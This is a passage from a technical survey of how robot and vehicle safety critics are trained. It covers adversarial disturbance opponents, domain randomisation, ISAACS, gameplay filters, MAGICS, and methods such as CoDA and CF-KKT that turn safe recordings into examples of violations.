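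Randomness in the opponent's policy doesn't solve this problem, because the policy usually draws each force from a bell curve around a single value. A narrow curve still gives a wind from one side, which the robot can learn to cancel, while a wide curve gives gusts from both sides that average out. Neither teaches the robot that a strong, steady wind could come from either direction.

Vinitsky and colleagues therefore train a population of opponents. Each episode uses one opponent chosen at random, and only that opponent learns from it. If the robot learns to resist a north wind, an opponent that pushes from the south gets more reward. The opponents start with different random weights, but nothing in the method forces them to behave differently, and Vinitsky and colleagues expect them to become identical if a task has only one kind of failure. Each opponent also gets fewer episodes to learn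 from as the population grows, about a tenth of the total when there are ten.

In tests on a hopper, a cheetah and a four-legged ant, training against one opponent did not consistently make the agent more robust, and new opponents could easily exploit the resulting policies. Training against a population of opponents improved robustness on all three robots. The opponents acted only through the robot's motors, so they could not imitate most of the changes in mass and friction used in testing.

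A single opponent could leave a safety critic with records of falls in only one direction. A population of opponents should produce more varied falls, but Vinitsky and colleagues measured how robust the policies were, not how varied the failures were.

### Does the opponent beat random variation?

The main alternative is domain randomisation, which needs no second learner. At the start of each episode, the simulator draws new random values for quantities such as mass and friction. *KiRAS* (2026), a study of four-legged robots, varied the payload from −0.5 to 0.25 kg and the friction coefficient from 0.5 to 1.25. It also delayed the motors' response by up to 15 milliseconds and, every five seconds, applied a random push that changed the robot's speed by up to 0.1 m/s.

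Domain randomisation optimises average performance over these conditions, so a policy can do well overall by sacrificing performance in a few difficult ones. Vinitsky and colleagues found that training against their population of adversaries gave comparable robustness without this weakness. The randomised agent was a strong baseline because it trained on the same ranges of mass and friction that the researchers used to tune the methods.

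The most informative recent comparison is Lee and Lee's, because every method used the same underlying learner and 20 random seeds. They tested the policies on two pendulum tasks, either with a constant sideways force or with changed masses. The table gives the average cost (lower is better) on the easier task, a single pendulum on a cart. Domain randomisation varied only the masses, and its ranges covered all the masses tested.

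| Training | No force | Force of 6 | Worst change in mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| No disturbance | 0.61 | 28.76 | 19.40 |
| Domain randomisation | 0.78 | 53.59 | 11.78 |
| Random forces | 1.45 | 41.01 | 39.23 |
| RARL | 0.59 | 28.48 | 21.85 |
| CoDRA | 1.91 | 34.14 | 16.67 |

Under a strong force, RARL did far better than domain randomisation but no better than training without disturbance. When the masses changed, domain randomisation had the lowest cost, and RARL did slightly worse than training without disturbance. This is evidence against the idea that resistance to forces carries over to other simulator errors.

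On the harder task, a pendulum with two links, training with random forces gave a lower cost than RARL for forces up to 2 and for eight of nine combinations of mass, while RARL did better at forces of 4 and 6. CoDRA had the lowest cost at every force. At a force of 4, its cost was 2.63, compared with 5.13 for RARL. The pendulum fell in 8% of episodes with CoDRA at that force, and in 54% to 100% with the five methods in the main comparison. When the masses changed, CoDRA's average advantage over random forces was too small to rule out chance.

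CoDRA may have succeeded because random forces tend to cancel out. Lee and Lee drew a new force at each step, with a standard deviation of 3. Over 50 steps, the average of such forces is typically only about 0.4 in either direction, whereas an opponent on this task could keep pushing one way with a force of up to 5. The test used a constant force, which is more like a sustained push than a series of random ones.

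Results on larger robots are mixed. *Keep on Going* (2025) compared the two approaches on humanoid robots, with the same kinds of disturbance and the same limit for both. The walking policy trained against an opponent performed better than the randomised one, with or without disturbances in the test. In Chen and colleagues' benchmark, a randomised agent did best when the dynamics changed. But this agent used SAC (soft actor-critic), a learning algorithm that generally scores higher on walking tasks than the algorithms the benchmark used for RARL. It had also trained with small changes to gravity, body shape and motor strength, and the main test made larger changes to the same quantities.

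Training an opponent also takes simulated experience: half of it in Pinto and colleagues' procedure, which collects separate episodes for each learner, if both get equal numbers of updates. On the pendulum tasks, plain RARL did not improve results enough to justify the extra experience under most conditions. Domain randomisation is the better starting point when engineers know which quantities are uncertain and can give a range for each. A restrained opponent is worth adding when the danger is a persistent force that random pushes rarely reproduce.

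None of these comparisons involved training a safety critic on the failures the methods produced, and a robust policy isn't necessarily a safe one. Chen and colleagues tested robot arms opening a drawer under altered physics. A randomised policy did the task as well as one trained with an explicit safety constraint, which succeeded 99.6% of the time. But the constrained policy stayed within the budget for joint-limit violations in 84% of episodes, while the randomised policy never did.

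## How is a safety critic trained against a worst-case opponent?

In RARL, the agent and its opponent compete over reward. They can instead compete over the safety margin, with the agent trying to keep its smallest margin as large as possible and the opponent trying to make it as small as possible. The critic then estimates the value of this game, which indicates whether the agent can avoid failure even under the worst disturbances the designer allows.

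### The safety game

The reachability equation for a single agent becomes a game when it includes a minimum over the disturbance d:

V(s) = min{l(s), max over a of min over d of V(s′)}

The next state s′ now depends on both the agent's action and the opponent's disturbance. V(s) is the smallest margin the agent will reach if the agent and the opponent both play as well as possible. If V(s) is positive, the agent has a policy that avoids failure whatever the opponent does within its limits. If it is negative, the opponent can force a failure, though the agent may still avoid one if the real disturbances are milder than the worst case.

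The order of the maximum and minimum in this equation means that the agent chooses an action first and the opponent responds to it. Suppose a robot can dodge an obstacle on the left or the right, and the opponent can block one side. If the robot moves first, the opponent blocks the side it chose, so V is negative. If the opponent had to move first, the robot would take the other side and V would be positive. Letting the opponent respond is more cautious because it covers the case in which a gust happens to be the worst one for the action the robot has just taken.

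### The disturbance bound sets the boundary

While the car is braking, weakening its brakes has the same effect as pushing it forward, so a stronger opponent again lengthens the stopping distance. The table also lists the values of two states at 10 m/s when the driver brakes fully and the opponent weakens the brakes as much as the designer allows.

| Weakest braking allowed | Stopping distance | V at 11 m | V at 20 m |
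|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s² (no opponent) | 10 m | +1 | +10 |
| 4 m/s² | 12.5 m | −1.5 | +7.5 |
| 1 m/s² | 50 m | −39 | −30 |

A critic that has learned the second row perfectly will rate 15 m as safe. If the real brakes fade to 3 m/s², the car needs 16.7 m to stop, so it crashes. A critic that has learned the third row will make the driver brake 50 m from every wall, which is needless if the brakes never become that weak.

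Nguyen, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Gameplay Filters*, defend worst-case analysis against the criticism that it is too cautious. They point out that engineers certify a lift for every load up to its limit, not for 95% of them. In their view, if a robot guards against disturbances nobody cares about, the bound on disturbances is wrong and the designer should change it.

### ISAACS trains three networks together

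Hsu, Nguyen and Fisac (2022), in *ISAACS* (iterative soft adversarial actor-critic for safety), turned the game into a training method. They add the same discount that Fisac and colleagues used for a single agent:

V(s) = (1 − γ) l(s) + γ max over a of min over d of min{l(s), V(s′)}

One network is the critic Q(s,a,d), which takes the disturbance as an input. The second is a fallback policy that tries to keep the agent safe, and the third is the opponent. For each simulated transition, training moves the critic's output toward

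(1 − γ) l(s′) + γ min{l(s′), Q(s′,a′,d′)}

where the fallback policy picks a′ and the opponent picks d′. If the next margin is 6 m, the critic's value there is −1.5 and γ is 0.99, the target is 0.06 − 1.485, or about −1.43. The fallback policy learns to raise the critic's output, and the opponent learns to lower it.

The exact equation takes a minimum over all allowed disturbances, but this target uses only the one the opponent picked. If that disturbance isn't the worst one, the target is too high. Suppose the opponent may weaken the car's brakes to 4 m/s² but has only learned to weaken them to 4.5 m/s². The car then stops within 11.1 m in every simulated contest, and the critic learns to rate 12 m as safe. With the brakes weakened to 4 m/s², the car would hit the wall at 2 m/s from that distance.

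Several parts of ISAACS keep the opponent strong. Hsu and colleagues first train the fallback policy without disturbances, then train an opponent to attack it, and finally train both together with the critic. In this last stage, they update the critic and the opponent more often than the fallback policy, so the opponent can adapt to a policy that changes slowly. In RARL, by contrast, designers often limit the opponent's strength so that the agent can learn its task.

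ISAACS also keeps a leaderboard of past fallback policies and past opponents. It periodically tests every fallback policy against every opponent and removes the worst performers. Each training episode uses an opponent from the leaderboard, with successful ones appearing more often. Like Vinitsky and colleagues' population, this discourages the agent from learning to beat only one attack.

The opponent can also act inside a learned world model. In *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026), the opponent alters the latent states the model predicts. A rollout stops once a measure of unfamiliarity passes a threshold, so the opponent can't win by steering the model into situations its training data doesn't cover.

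### A check against every allowed disturbance

Hsu and colleagues tested ISAACS on a simulated race car with five state variables, few enough to compute the true worst case on a grid of about 91 million cells. The car had to stay on a straight road, avoid five obstacles and not turn sideways. Compared with the grid solution, the critic had a false-safe rate of 1.4% and a false-unsafe rate of 20.4%. Against the true worst-case disturbance, the fallback policy failed from 10.4% of the states in which the best possible policy would have stayed safe.

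The learned opponent was weaker than the true worst case. In 12% of the states from which the fallback policy fails under the worst disturbance, a simulated contest with the learned opponent ended safely.

Because of these errors, Hsu and colleagues base their guarantee on a check before each action rather than on the critic or the opponent. Their filter first simulates the proposed action followed by the fallback policy, without any disturbance. It then adds a steering rule that pulls the car back toward this path, and computes a region around each future position that contains everywhere an allowed disturbance could push the car. The filter accepts the action if no region touches the failure set and the steering stays within the car's limits.

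Hsu and colleagues prove that a car that passes this check can stay safe for at least the length of the simulation plus one step, under every disturbance within the bound. The proof does not cover disturbances outside the bound. It also requires a limit on the error from approximating the car's motion with linear equations. In the experiments, they widened the disturbance bound by 5% to allow for this error, but did not prove that this practical margin was large enough.

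The team then compared filters against the true worst-case disturbance. A filter that used only the sign of the critic's value kept the car safe in 94% of runs. Simulating a contest with the learned opponent raised this to 99%, and checking all allowed disturbances over the next five seconds raised it to 100%. The critic-only filter also reached 100% when it required a value above 0.05 instead of zero, but finding that threshold takes trial and error. All these runs began in states from which the fallback policy was known to survive, so the percentages don't include failures of the fallback policy itself.

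### The gameplay filter

The check against every disturbance becomes too cautious or too slow for a robot with many joints. Nguyen and colleagues therefore returned to simulating a contest with the learned opponent, and succeeded on four-legged robots with 36 state variables. Their gameplay filter runs one contest in a physics simulator, where the robot takes the proposed action and then follows the fallback policy while the opponent pushes it throughout. If the robot reaches a stable crouch within three seconds without falling, the filter allows the action. Otherwise, the fallback policy takes over.

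Reaching a stable crouch is part of the game during training as well. With a second margin t(s) that is positive when the robot is in the crouch, the equation becomes

V(s) = min{l(s), max{t(s), max over a of min over d of V(s′)}}

This rules out mistaking a state for safe because the lookahead is too short. A robot that is still upright after three seconds may be about to fall, but one that has reached a stable crouch can stay there. In simulation, shortening the match made this filter intervene more often, whereas it made a filter that only checked for falls allow more of them.

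Nguyen and colleagues found that the critic's own value was often unreliable or too cautious. A simulated match requires less guessing, because it runs the fallback policy the robot will actually use, and the simulator computes the motion. Only the disturbance has to be guessed. If the robot falls in the match, and the simulator is accurate, then an allowed disturbance can topple the robot when it takes the proposed action and then follows the fallback policy. If the robot stays up, the match shows only that this particular opponent couldn't topple it.

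During training, the opponent could push any point on the robot's torso, in any direction, with a force of up to 50 newtons. In the hardware tests, people pulled a Ghost Robotics S40 walking robot with a rope, or made it cross sloping ground and foam mounds that were not part of its training.

| S40 robot | Tugging: runs without a fall | Tugs withstood | Uneven ground: runs without a fall |
|---|---|---|---|
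| Gameplay filter | 7 of 10 | 53 of 56 | 10 of 10 |
| Critic's value as filter | 4 of 10 | 22 of 28 | 5 of 10 |
| No filter | 0 of 10 | 6 of 16 | 5 of 10 |

People can't pull a rope the same way twice, and Nguyen and colleagues warn against reading too much into small differences. The gameplay filter also slowed the robot. On uneven ground, successful runs took an average of 41 seconds with the filter and 16 without one. On a second robot, the Unitree Go2, the filter prevented falls in eight of ten tugging runs, compared with seven for the manufacturer's walking controller.

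In a further test, the fallback policy withstood pulls of at least 100 newtons from every direction tested, while a policy trained on random forces gave way at 43 to 72 newtons. Nguyen and colleagues explain that random forces are very unlikely to include the worst one when the force can vary in many ways. However, a simple controller that held the robot in its crouch withstood at least 140 newtons, which shows that much of the robot's safety comes from getting into that position.

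### MAGICS and what its convergence proof covers

Neither ISAACS nor the gameplay filter has a proof that training converges, and the updates can cycle, as they can in RARL. To address this, *MAGICS* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) sets the opponent's learning rate higher than the agent's by a fixed ratio, so that the opponent stays close to its best response.

The other change concerns the critic. An ordinary update treats both policies as fixed, although they learn from the critic and will change when it does. MAGICS includes their expected response. If ω, θ and ψ are the parameters of the critic, the agent and the opponent, and L is the critic's error, the critic follows the gradient

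dL/dω = ∂L/∂ω + (dθ/dω) · ∂L/∂θ + (dψ/dω) · ∂L/∂ψ

The first term is the ordinary update. The other two estimate how the agent and the opponent would react to a change in the critic, and how those reactions would change the critic's error. With soft actor-critic, computing these two terms exactly makes each update take about 10.5 times as much computation, and an approximation reduces this to about 1.8 times.

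Wang and colleagues prove that training converges to an equilibrium if it starts close enough and the opponent learns fast enough. This guarantee is local, and nobody can tell beforehand whether a new network starts close enough for it to apply. The equilibrium is also local, meaning that the opponent can't improve by changing its policy slightly, but a very different attack might still succeed. For example, an opponent that always pushes from the north may have found the best angle for a northerly push without ever trying one from the south.

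MAGICS produced stronger opponents in some experiments but not others. In one task, a controller had to swing up a pendulum and keep it upright while an opponent worked against it. With soft actor-critic, three different controllers won 80% to 83% of games against an ordinary opponent, but only 52% to 67% against the MAGICS opponent. An opponent trained without the change to the critic was about as strong, so most of this difference came from the MAGICS opponent's faster learning. With a simpler learning algorithm, the MAGICS opponent was no stronger than the ordinary one, although the MAGICS controller was clearly better.

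These pendulum games used a task reward. To train for safety, Wang and colleagues combined the same updates with the critic target from ISAACS. On a four-legged robot, the resulting policy withstood tugs from several angles, while a policy trained without the changes fell under weaker tugs.

### The touchdown game

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Safety into Competence*, used MAGICS to prepare robots for a contest against a real opponent. Two Go2 robots start at opposite ends of a 5.2 by 3 metre field, and each tries to reach the other's line first. A robot loses at once if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision.

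S2C (safety to competence) has two stages. In the first, which ignores touchdowns, MAGICS trains a critic, a fallback policy and an adversary that tries only to make the robot fail. In the second, the robots learn to play the game with a safety filter that uses the trained critic and fallback policy. The filter searches for an action that the critic rates as safe and that is as close as possible to the proposed one. If it finds none, it uses the fallback policy. The robot keeps the same filter in real matches.

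Wu and colleagues prove that this separation sacrifices no performance if the filters are perfect. A perfect filter leaves every safe action unchanged, so any safe tactic that would help a player is still available in the filtered game. Two policies that are best responses to each other in the filtered game are therefore also best responses among all safe policies. The proof doesn't cover learned filters, which are imperfect, or opponents that may take unsafe actions.

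The team compared S2C with four ways of teaching safety and the game together. They also tested each of the four with the S2C filter added after training.

| Method | Games won | Games without own violation | Won, with filter added | Without own violation, with filter added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S2C | – | – | 76.5% | 90.0% |
| Episode ends at a violation | 56.0% | 84.2% | 51.3% | 87.6% |
| Fixed penalty for violations | 52.8% | 75.9% | 53.5% | 89.2% |
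| Limit on violations (CPO) | 37.6% | 65.3% | 40.5% | 84.3% |
| Adjustable penalty | 37.2% | 69.1% | 44.6% | 91.5% |

Adding the filter after training made every method safer but hardly changed how often each one won. Wu and colleagues explain that policies trained without the filter kept proposing actions that the filter had to correct. S2C's policy had learned tactics that rarely triggered the filter.

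In a version with an attacker and a defender, a human played against the robot ten times in each role. The S2C robot scored in seven attacks and held off the human in seven defences, with three violations in total. The best rival scored in five attacks and held off the human in six defences, with six violations. CPO's defender had no violations, but only because it wandered across the field without challenging the human, who got past it every time.

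Even S2C broke a safety rule in 10% of the simulated games. A perfect filter would have prevented every violation in games that started from a position where safety was possible, so the learned critic and fallback policy are still imperfect.

### Can a stronger opponent still win?

If an agent can beat the worst-case opponent from some state, it can beat every other allowed opponent from there too. This doesn't follow if the training opponent is weaker than the worst case, because the critic hasn't been trained to warn of stronger attacks. The most direct way to look for such attacks is to stop training the filter and train a new opponent to defeat it.

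Nguyen and colleagues trained a separate opponent against each controller in simulation. They then played 1,000 games for every pairing of controller and opponent, using the same 1,000 starting states for each pairing. The table shows how often the robot stayed upright.

| Controller | Opponent trained against fallback policy | Opponent trained against gameplay filter | Opponent trained against critic filter | Random forces |
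|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fallback policy alone | 37% | 17% | 44% | 88% |
| Gameplay filter | 42% | 3% | 45% | 84% |
| Critic's value as filter | 37% | 10% | 44% | 86% |

A test with random forces would have given the gameplay filter a safe rate of 84%, but the rate was only 3% against an opponent trained to beat it. Some of the starting states may have been impossible to save, but that doesn't explain all the losses. Against the same opponent, the fallback policy alone, without the walking policy, kept the robot upright in 17% of games. So in at least 140 of the 1,000 games, the robot fell with the filter but would have stayed upright with the fallback policy alone.

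These results also show that an opponent's strength depends on timing and location as well as force. On hardware, the Go2 withstood one tug of 215 newtons, more than four times the training limit. The simulated opponents had to stay within that limit but could choose where and when to push.

Training a new opponent against a filter doesn't establish the filter's worst-case safe rate either. The critic filter stayed safe in 44% of games against the opponent trained to defeat it, but in only 10% against the one trained to defeat the gameplay filter. The first opponent had missed attacks that the second one found. A filter's safe rate against any one opponent is therefore only an upper limit on its worst-case safe rate.

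The same caution applies to the touchdown game. Wu and colleagues measured each method's exploitability as the net win rate of its strongest opponent (wins minus losses, as a share of all games). S2C scored 0.11, and the other methods scored between 0.54 and 0.75. But all the opponents came from the nine methods in the comparison, and none had trained specifically to beat the finished S2C robot.

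A proof must cover every allowed disturbance, as the grid solution and the region check in ISAACS do. Grids are practical only for small systems, and Hsu and colleagues tested the region check only on the simulated race car. For larger robots, Nguyen and colleagues advise against relying solely on a gameplay filter where a catastrophic failure would be unacceptable.

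## Can safe recordings be turned into examples of violation?

Search procedures and trained opponents need a simulator or a learned model in which the machine can fail. Researchers can also edit recordings of safe operation until they show a violation. Suppose a recording shows a car braking gently from 10 m/s and stopping after 20 m. Researchers could change part of the state by inserting a second car from another recording, change the action by removing the braking, or change the constraint by placing a wall 15 m ahead.

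Each edit relies on a different assumption. Inserting a car into a recording is valid only if it and the recorded car would not have affected each other. Changing an action requires predicting how the car would have responded. Moving a wall doesn't require simulating any new motion before the impact, but it can make an avoidable crash look inevitable.

### Recombining recorded motions

*Counterfactual Data Augmentation using Locally Factored Dynamics* (Pitis, Creager and Garg, 2020) introduces CoDA, a method that swaps objects between recordings. It relies on the fact that most objects don't affect each other at any given moment. In billiards, for example, most balls roll without touching another after the opening break. If a red ball crosses one end of the table in one recording and a blue ball crosses the other end in a second recording, both could have happened at once.

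CoDA works on single transitions. A function called a mask lists which objects and actions influence each object's next state. CoDA takes two transitions and finds a group of objects that is independent of everything else in both. It copies the group's state, action and next state from one transition into the other, then applies the mask to the new combination and discards it if the group is no longer independent. With n transitions and m independent groups, there are up to n^m combinations, so 1,000 transitions with two independent objects could yield a million.

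The mask can come from the simulator, a trained network or a simple rule. In one task with sliding pucks, Pitis and colleagues treated objects as independent if they were more than 10 cm apart.

The method improves training on small datasets. In a version of the video game Pong, an agent trained on 25,000 recorded transitions had a success rate of 13.2%. Adding an equal number of recombined transitions raised it to 43.8%, while adding the predictions of a learned dynamics model raised it only to 18.5%. With 250,000 recorded transitions, the agent reached 78.2% without recombined data and 85.0% with it.

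### Where recombination fails

CoDA can't produce events such as collisions. Suppose one recording shows a car heading east at 10 m/s, 5 m before an empty crossing, and another shows a car heading north at the same speed and distance from the crossing. Half a second later, each car is in the middle of the crossing. Combining the two transitions gives two cars that start about 7 m apart and end up in the same place.

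An accurate mask would show that the cars affect each other during this half second, so CoDA would discard the transition. If the mask treated cars more than 5 m apart as independent, CoDA would keep it. The cars would then pass through each other, and if the editor had copied the labels from the original recordings, both labels would be "no collision". The independence assumption therefore fails during the collision, which is the event a safety critic needs to learn about.

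A generator for safety critics could instead keep the combined recording up to the first overlap and label that overlap a collision, since the cars don't touch before then. But drivers also react to what they see. Both of these drivers crossed at full speed because the crossing was empty, and either might have braked for the other. A distance rule that works for pucks would miss much of this interaction between drivers.

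Pitis and colleagues point out that CoDA shifts the training data toward moments without interaction, and they limit this by controlling the ratio of real to recombined data. They also warn that a poor mask can create causally invalid data that harms the agent.

### Predicting the next state after recombination

*MoCoDA* (Pitis, Creager and colleagues, 2022) recombines only the starting states and actions, then predicts the next states with a learned dynamics model. The model uses the mask to ignore irrelevant objects. This lets MoCoDA handle cases where two objects depend on the same thing, such as two boxes that a robot pushes with one hook. CoDA can't exchange those boxes separately.

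In one experiment, the recordings showed a simulated robot sweeping one of two boxes to the side of a table, but the task was to sweep both. An agent trained on the recordings alone succeeded 0.7% of the time, compared with 38.7% when MoCoDA's data was added. Balancing the data so that all combinations of box positions were about equally common raised the success rate to 84.0%. With a model that didn't use the mask, the balanced data gave a success rate of only 26.0%.

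The model predicts well only if the recordings contain enough examples of the factors that jointly determine an object's next state. For a car on an open road, those factors are its own speed and controls. For a car touching another, they include the other car's position and speed, so the model needs recordings of cars in contact, which a safety critic's designers lack. MoCoDA can still produce new trajectories leading up to a collision, as long as a separate rule recognises the contact.

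Pitis and colleagues also explain why a value function can't treat distant objects separately even when the dynamics model can. Pool balls that are far apart now may collide later, so the best shot depends on all their positions. A safety critic likewise has to train on combined states to learn that two cars are on course to collide. The CoDA and MoCoDA experiments measured success at a task and didn't train a safety critic.

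### Altering a driver's path

Researchers at Waymo, a self-driving car company, changed the driver's actions instead of the car's surroundings. In *ChauffeurNet*, Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) trained a network to imitate 30 million examples of expert driving, about 60 days' worth, with no real collisions. With imitation alone, the network would, for example, get stuck behind a parked vehicle on a narrow street or hit it, when it could have steered around it.

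The team therefore moved the midpoint of some recorded paths by up to half a metre along each axis and changed the car's heading there by up to 60 degrees. They fitted a smooth curve from the original start through the new midpoint to the original end. They discarded curves that turned too sharply, but kept those that left the road or hit another vehicle.

This was easy because the network's input was a top-down drawing with vehicles as boxes. Altering camera images to match a new path would have been much harder. An additional loss used the same drawing to detect collisions by measuring the overlap between the car's predicted box and the boxes of other road users. Altered examples counted a tenth as much as real ones, so that the network wouldn't learn to drive erratically. The finished network drove a real car.

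ChauffeurNet is a driving policy, and its altered paths would need further checks before a safety critic could learn from them. The curve fitting limits how sharply the car turns but doesn't simulate tyres or brakes. If an altered path swerves away from an obstacle later than a real car could, the critic learns to treat a state as recoverable when a collision is already unavoidable. The other vehicles also follow their recorded paths whatever the car does.

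### CF-KKT: violations inferred from an expert's restraint

ChauffeurNet's designers knew what a collision looked like, but *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) considers an expert who obeys an unwritten rule. Its method, CF-KKT, assumes that the expert collects as much reward as the rule allows, so any behaviour that would have earned more must break the rule.

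The method first trains a dynamics model on the expert's recordings. It then takes 24 consecutive steps from a recording and creates 64 altered versions by adding random noise to the actions. The model predicts the outcome of each version, and also of the expert's own actions, from the same starting state. Each predicted sequence receives the score

J = r₀ + γr₁ + … + γ²³r₂₃ + γ²⁴W(x₂₄)

where r is the reward at each step and W(x₂₄) estimates how much reward the expert would still collect from the final state. Without W, the method might favour a short burst of reward that leaves the robot badly placed. If an altered version scores higher than the expert's, CF-KKT labels it a violation.

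Zhang and colleagues prove that this inference is correct under ideal conditions. If an altered version scored higher without ever breaking the rule, the expert could have followed it for 24 steps and continued as well as possible from there, earning more without a violation. This would contradict the assumption that the expert was optimal. The proof also requires an exact dynamics model and an exact W, which must be minus infinity if every continuation from the final state breaks the rule.

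A network learns from the labels to score each state. The training loss pushes the average score over a labelled sequence below −1, under the sign convention for margin functions. Like Nakamura and colleagues' failure classifier, this network learns only the failure set and could supply the margin function for a safety critic.

### What the expert's own states add

The second part of CF-KKT uses the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions, a standard mathematical test for an optimum under constraints. Leaving out the term for the dynamics, they require that

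∇r + λ∇l = 0, with l ≥ 0, λ ≥ 0 and λ·l = 0

Here ∇r is the direction in which reward increases fastest, and λ measures how strongly the constraint holds the expert back. Suppose a driver gets more reward by going faster, and l is the speed limit minus the current speed. Below the limit, l is positive, so λ must be zero, and an optimal driver would have nothing to gain from more speed. An optimal driver who could get more reward by speeding up but doesn't must therefore be at the limit.

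The network learns from this where to place the boundary. The full conditions link every step of a recording to the next, but training with them was numerically unstable, so Zhang and colleagues apply them to each transition separately.

They tested the parts of the method on five simulated walking and running tasks with hidden rules, such as a speed limit or a maximum joint angle. The table averages the results over the tasks. On average, 53% of the test transitions were actually permitted.

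| Training signal | AUC (chance is 0.5) | Transitions rated as permitted |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined violations only | 0.78 | 0% |
| Imagined violations, with expert states labelled safe | 0.65 | 6% |
| KKT conditions only | 0.56 | 71% |
| Full CF-KKT | 0.75 | 40% |

The second row describes the simplest way to train a classifier without real violations, but the resulting network rejected almost everything the expert hadn't done. With the KKT conditions added, the network accepted far more of the permitted behaviour, though it was still too cautious on average.

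### When the expert is not optimal

CF-KKT mislabels behaviour if the expert leaves reward uncollected for any reason other than the constraint. Suppose the speed limit is 10 m/s and a cautious driver stays at 9 m/s. An imagined version of the drive at 9.5 m/s earns more reward, so CF-KKT labels it a violation even though it is legal. The network then places the limit too low, which is a false-unsafe error.

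A related experiment shows an error in this direction. Zhang and colleagues assumed they knew the form of the rule, a line the robot must not cross, and used the KKT conditions for an optimum to estimate the line's position from one expert recording. The true position was −3. The estimate was −2.98 for a simulated cheetah but −2.05 for a four-legged ant, which wrongly forbids the space between −3 and −2.05. The ant's recordings fitted the KKT conditions less well, which Zhang and colleagues consider consistent with the larger error.

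CF-KKT also misses hazards that offer no reward. If driving into a ditch slows the car down, the imagined path that ends in the ditch scores lower than the expert's path, and the method discards it. The method can find violations that would raise the driver's reward, such as speeding, but many failures that matter for a safety critic, such as falling over, would not. The KKT conditions don't help with these failures, because the expert gives up no reward by avoiding them.

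### When the dynamics model is wrong

The comparison between altered and expert actions depends on the dynamics model, which was trained only on expert behaviour. Using the model to predict the results of both cancels some of its errors, but the altered actions can take the robot far from the recordings. In the walking and running tasks, actions range from −1 to 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 2, so if the expert's action was 0, about 62% of the altered actions end up at one of the limits.

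Model errors can make legal alternatives look better than the expert. Suppose 64 altered versions are all legal and each would actually earn 1 point less than the expert. If the errors in the predicted difference follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 point, about ten of the 64 will appear to earn more, and CF-KKT will label those ten as violations. CureWM instead executes the altered actions and records the real outcome, but this gives up the advantage of never acting unsafely.

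Zhang and colleagues checked their labels by applying the hidden rule to the predicted states. The last column of the table gives the share of violating states in the benchmark's recordings of less skilled policies.

| Task and forbidden condition | Labelled sequences with a violation | Violating at first step | Violating at last step | Violating in other recordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, speed above 0.5 | 100% | 87% | 81% | 23% |
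| Ant, joints turning too fast | 100% | 100% | 100% | 37% |
| Hopper, foot angle above 0.3 | 92% | 8% | 72% | 55% |
| Cheetah, position below −3 | 95% | 0% | 83% | 49% |
| Walker, speed above 1 | 100% | 100% | 95% | 74% |

Almost every labelled sequence contained a violation, which supports the method. But violent random actions may break these rules whether or not they earn more reward, and Zhang and colleagues didn't report how often the sequences they rejected contained violations. The check also used states predicted by the learned model, so it doesn't show that a real robot would have reached them.

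On the hopper and cheetah tasks, most or all sequences began legally and broke the rule later. CF-KKT lowers the average score of the whole sequence, so it can also lower the scores of the early, permitted states. A safety critic built on these scores would treat some permitted states before a violation as violations.

### How well CF-KKT works

Zhang and colleagues tested their method, CF-KKT, in four simulated mazes by comparing the forbidden region it inferred with the true one. They divided the area where the two regions overlapped by the total area they covered, so a perfect match would score 1. CF-KKT averaged 0.71, and ICSDICE, an earlier method that also received recordings with possible violations, averaged 0.43. They counted the 15% of positions that each method rated worst as forbidden, so the test measures the shape of the region more than the choice of threshold.

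A planner that used CF-KKT's maps spent 4% to 9% of its time in forbidden areas, compared with 14% to 21% for ICSDICE. Even with the true map, the planner spent up to 6% of its time there, because its controller cut across corners.

On the five walking and running tasks, policies trained with CF-KKT's rule committed 35% to 97% fewer violations than those trained with ICSDICE's. For the ant with a speed limit, violations fell from 87.5 to 2.8 steps per 1,000, and reward fell by about 10%. The walker still broke its speed limit in 74 of 1,000 steps. CF-KKT learned its rules from expert data alone, but those rules were then used to filter a larger dataset that included unsafe behaviour, and the policies were trained on the filtered data.

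The method also requires the reward function that the expert was trying to maximize. When the researchers replaced this function with a network trained to predict reward, violations increased on all five tasks. Training the network to match the true reward's gradients as well reduced violations, but this requires access to those gradients.

### Moving the wall

Changing the constraint avoids having to predict new motion. The car that brakes at 2.5 m/s² from 10 m/s stops after 20 m on an empty road. If an editor places a wall 15 m from the start, the recording shows a crash at 5 m/s. The recorded motion is correct up to the impact, and the editor discards the rest.

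As with the timid driver described earlier, full braking at 5 m/s² would have prevented the crash. The table shows when it became inevitable.

| Time | Distance to the wall | Speed | Distance needed with full braking | Doomed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 15.0 m | 10.0 m/s | 10.0 m | No |
| 0.5 s | 10.3 m | 8.8 m/s | 7.7 m | No |
| 1.0 s | 6.3 m | 7.5 m/s | 5.6 m | No |
| 1.5 s | 2.8 m | 6.3 m/s | 3.9 m | Yes |
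| 2.0 s | 0 m | 5.0 m/s | – | Crash |

The car crosses the hazard boundary after about 1.2 seconds, 5 m from the wall. The recording is a valid example of a violation, but labeling all of it unsafe would be wrong for more than half of its length.

The Bellman update doesn't solve this on its own. If the training data contains only gentle braking, the best action in it at 15 m leads to a crash. The data also needs a recording of a car braking fully from 10 m/s, judged against the same wall. That car stops with 5 m to spare, so a critic that takes the better of the two actions can rate the starting state as safe.

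If a critic is meant for a particular driver, adding a wall to the recording exaggerates how likely that driver is to crash. The driver braked gently because the road was clear, and would probably have braked harder for a wall.

### Hindsight relabelling

Reinforcement learning researchers have long used the same idea to turn failures into successes. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski et al., 2017) gives the example of a hockey player whose shot passes to the right of the net. The player can still learn from the miss how to score if the net were further to the right. The paper's algorithm stores each attempt twice, once with the original goal and once with a goal that the attempt reached.

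Hindsight relabelling works because the goal influences which actions the agent chooses but not what those actions do. In a test where the agent had to match a target string of bits by flipping one at a time, a standard learner succeeded on strings of up to 13 bits, while a learner using hindsight relabelling succeeded on strings of up to 50. *GCHR* (2025) uses the same principle, replacing the goal with a state reached later in the recording.

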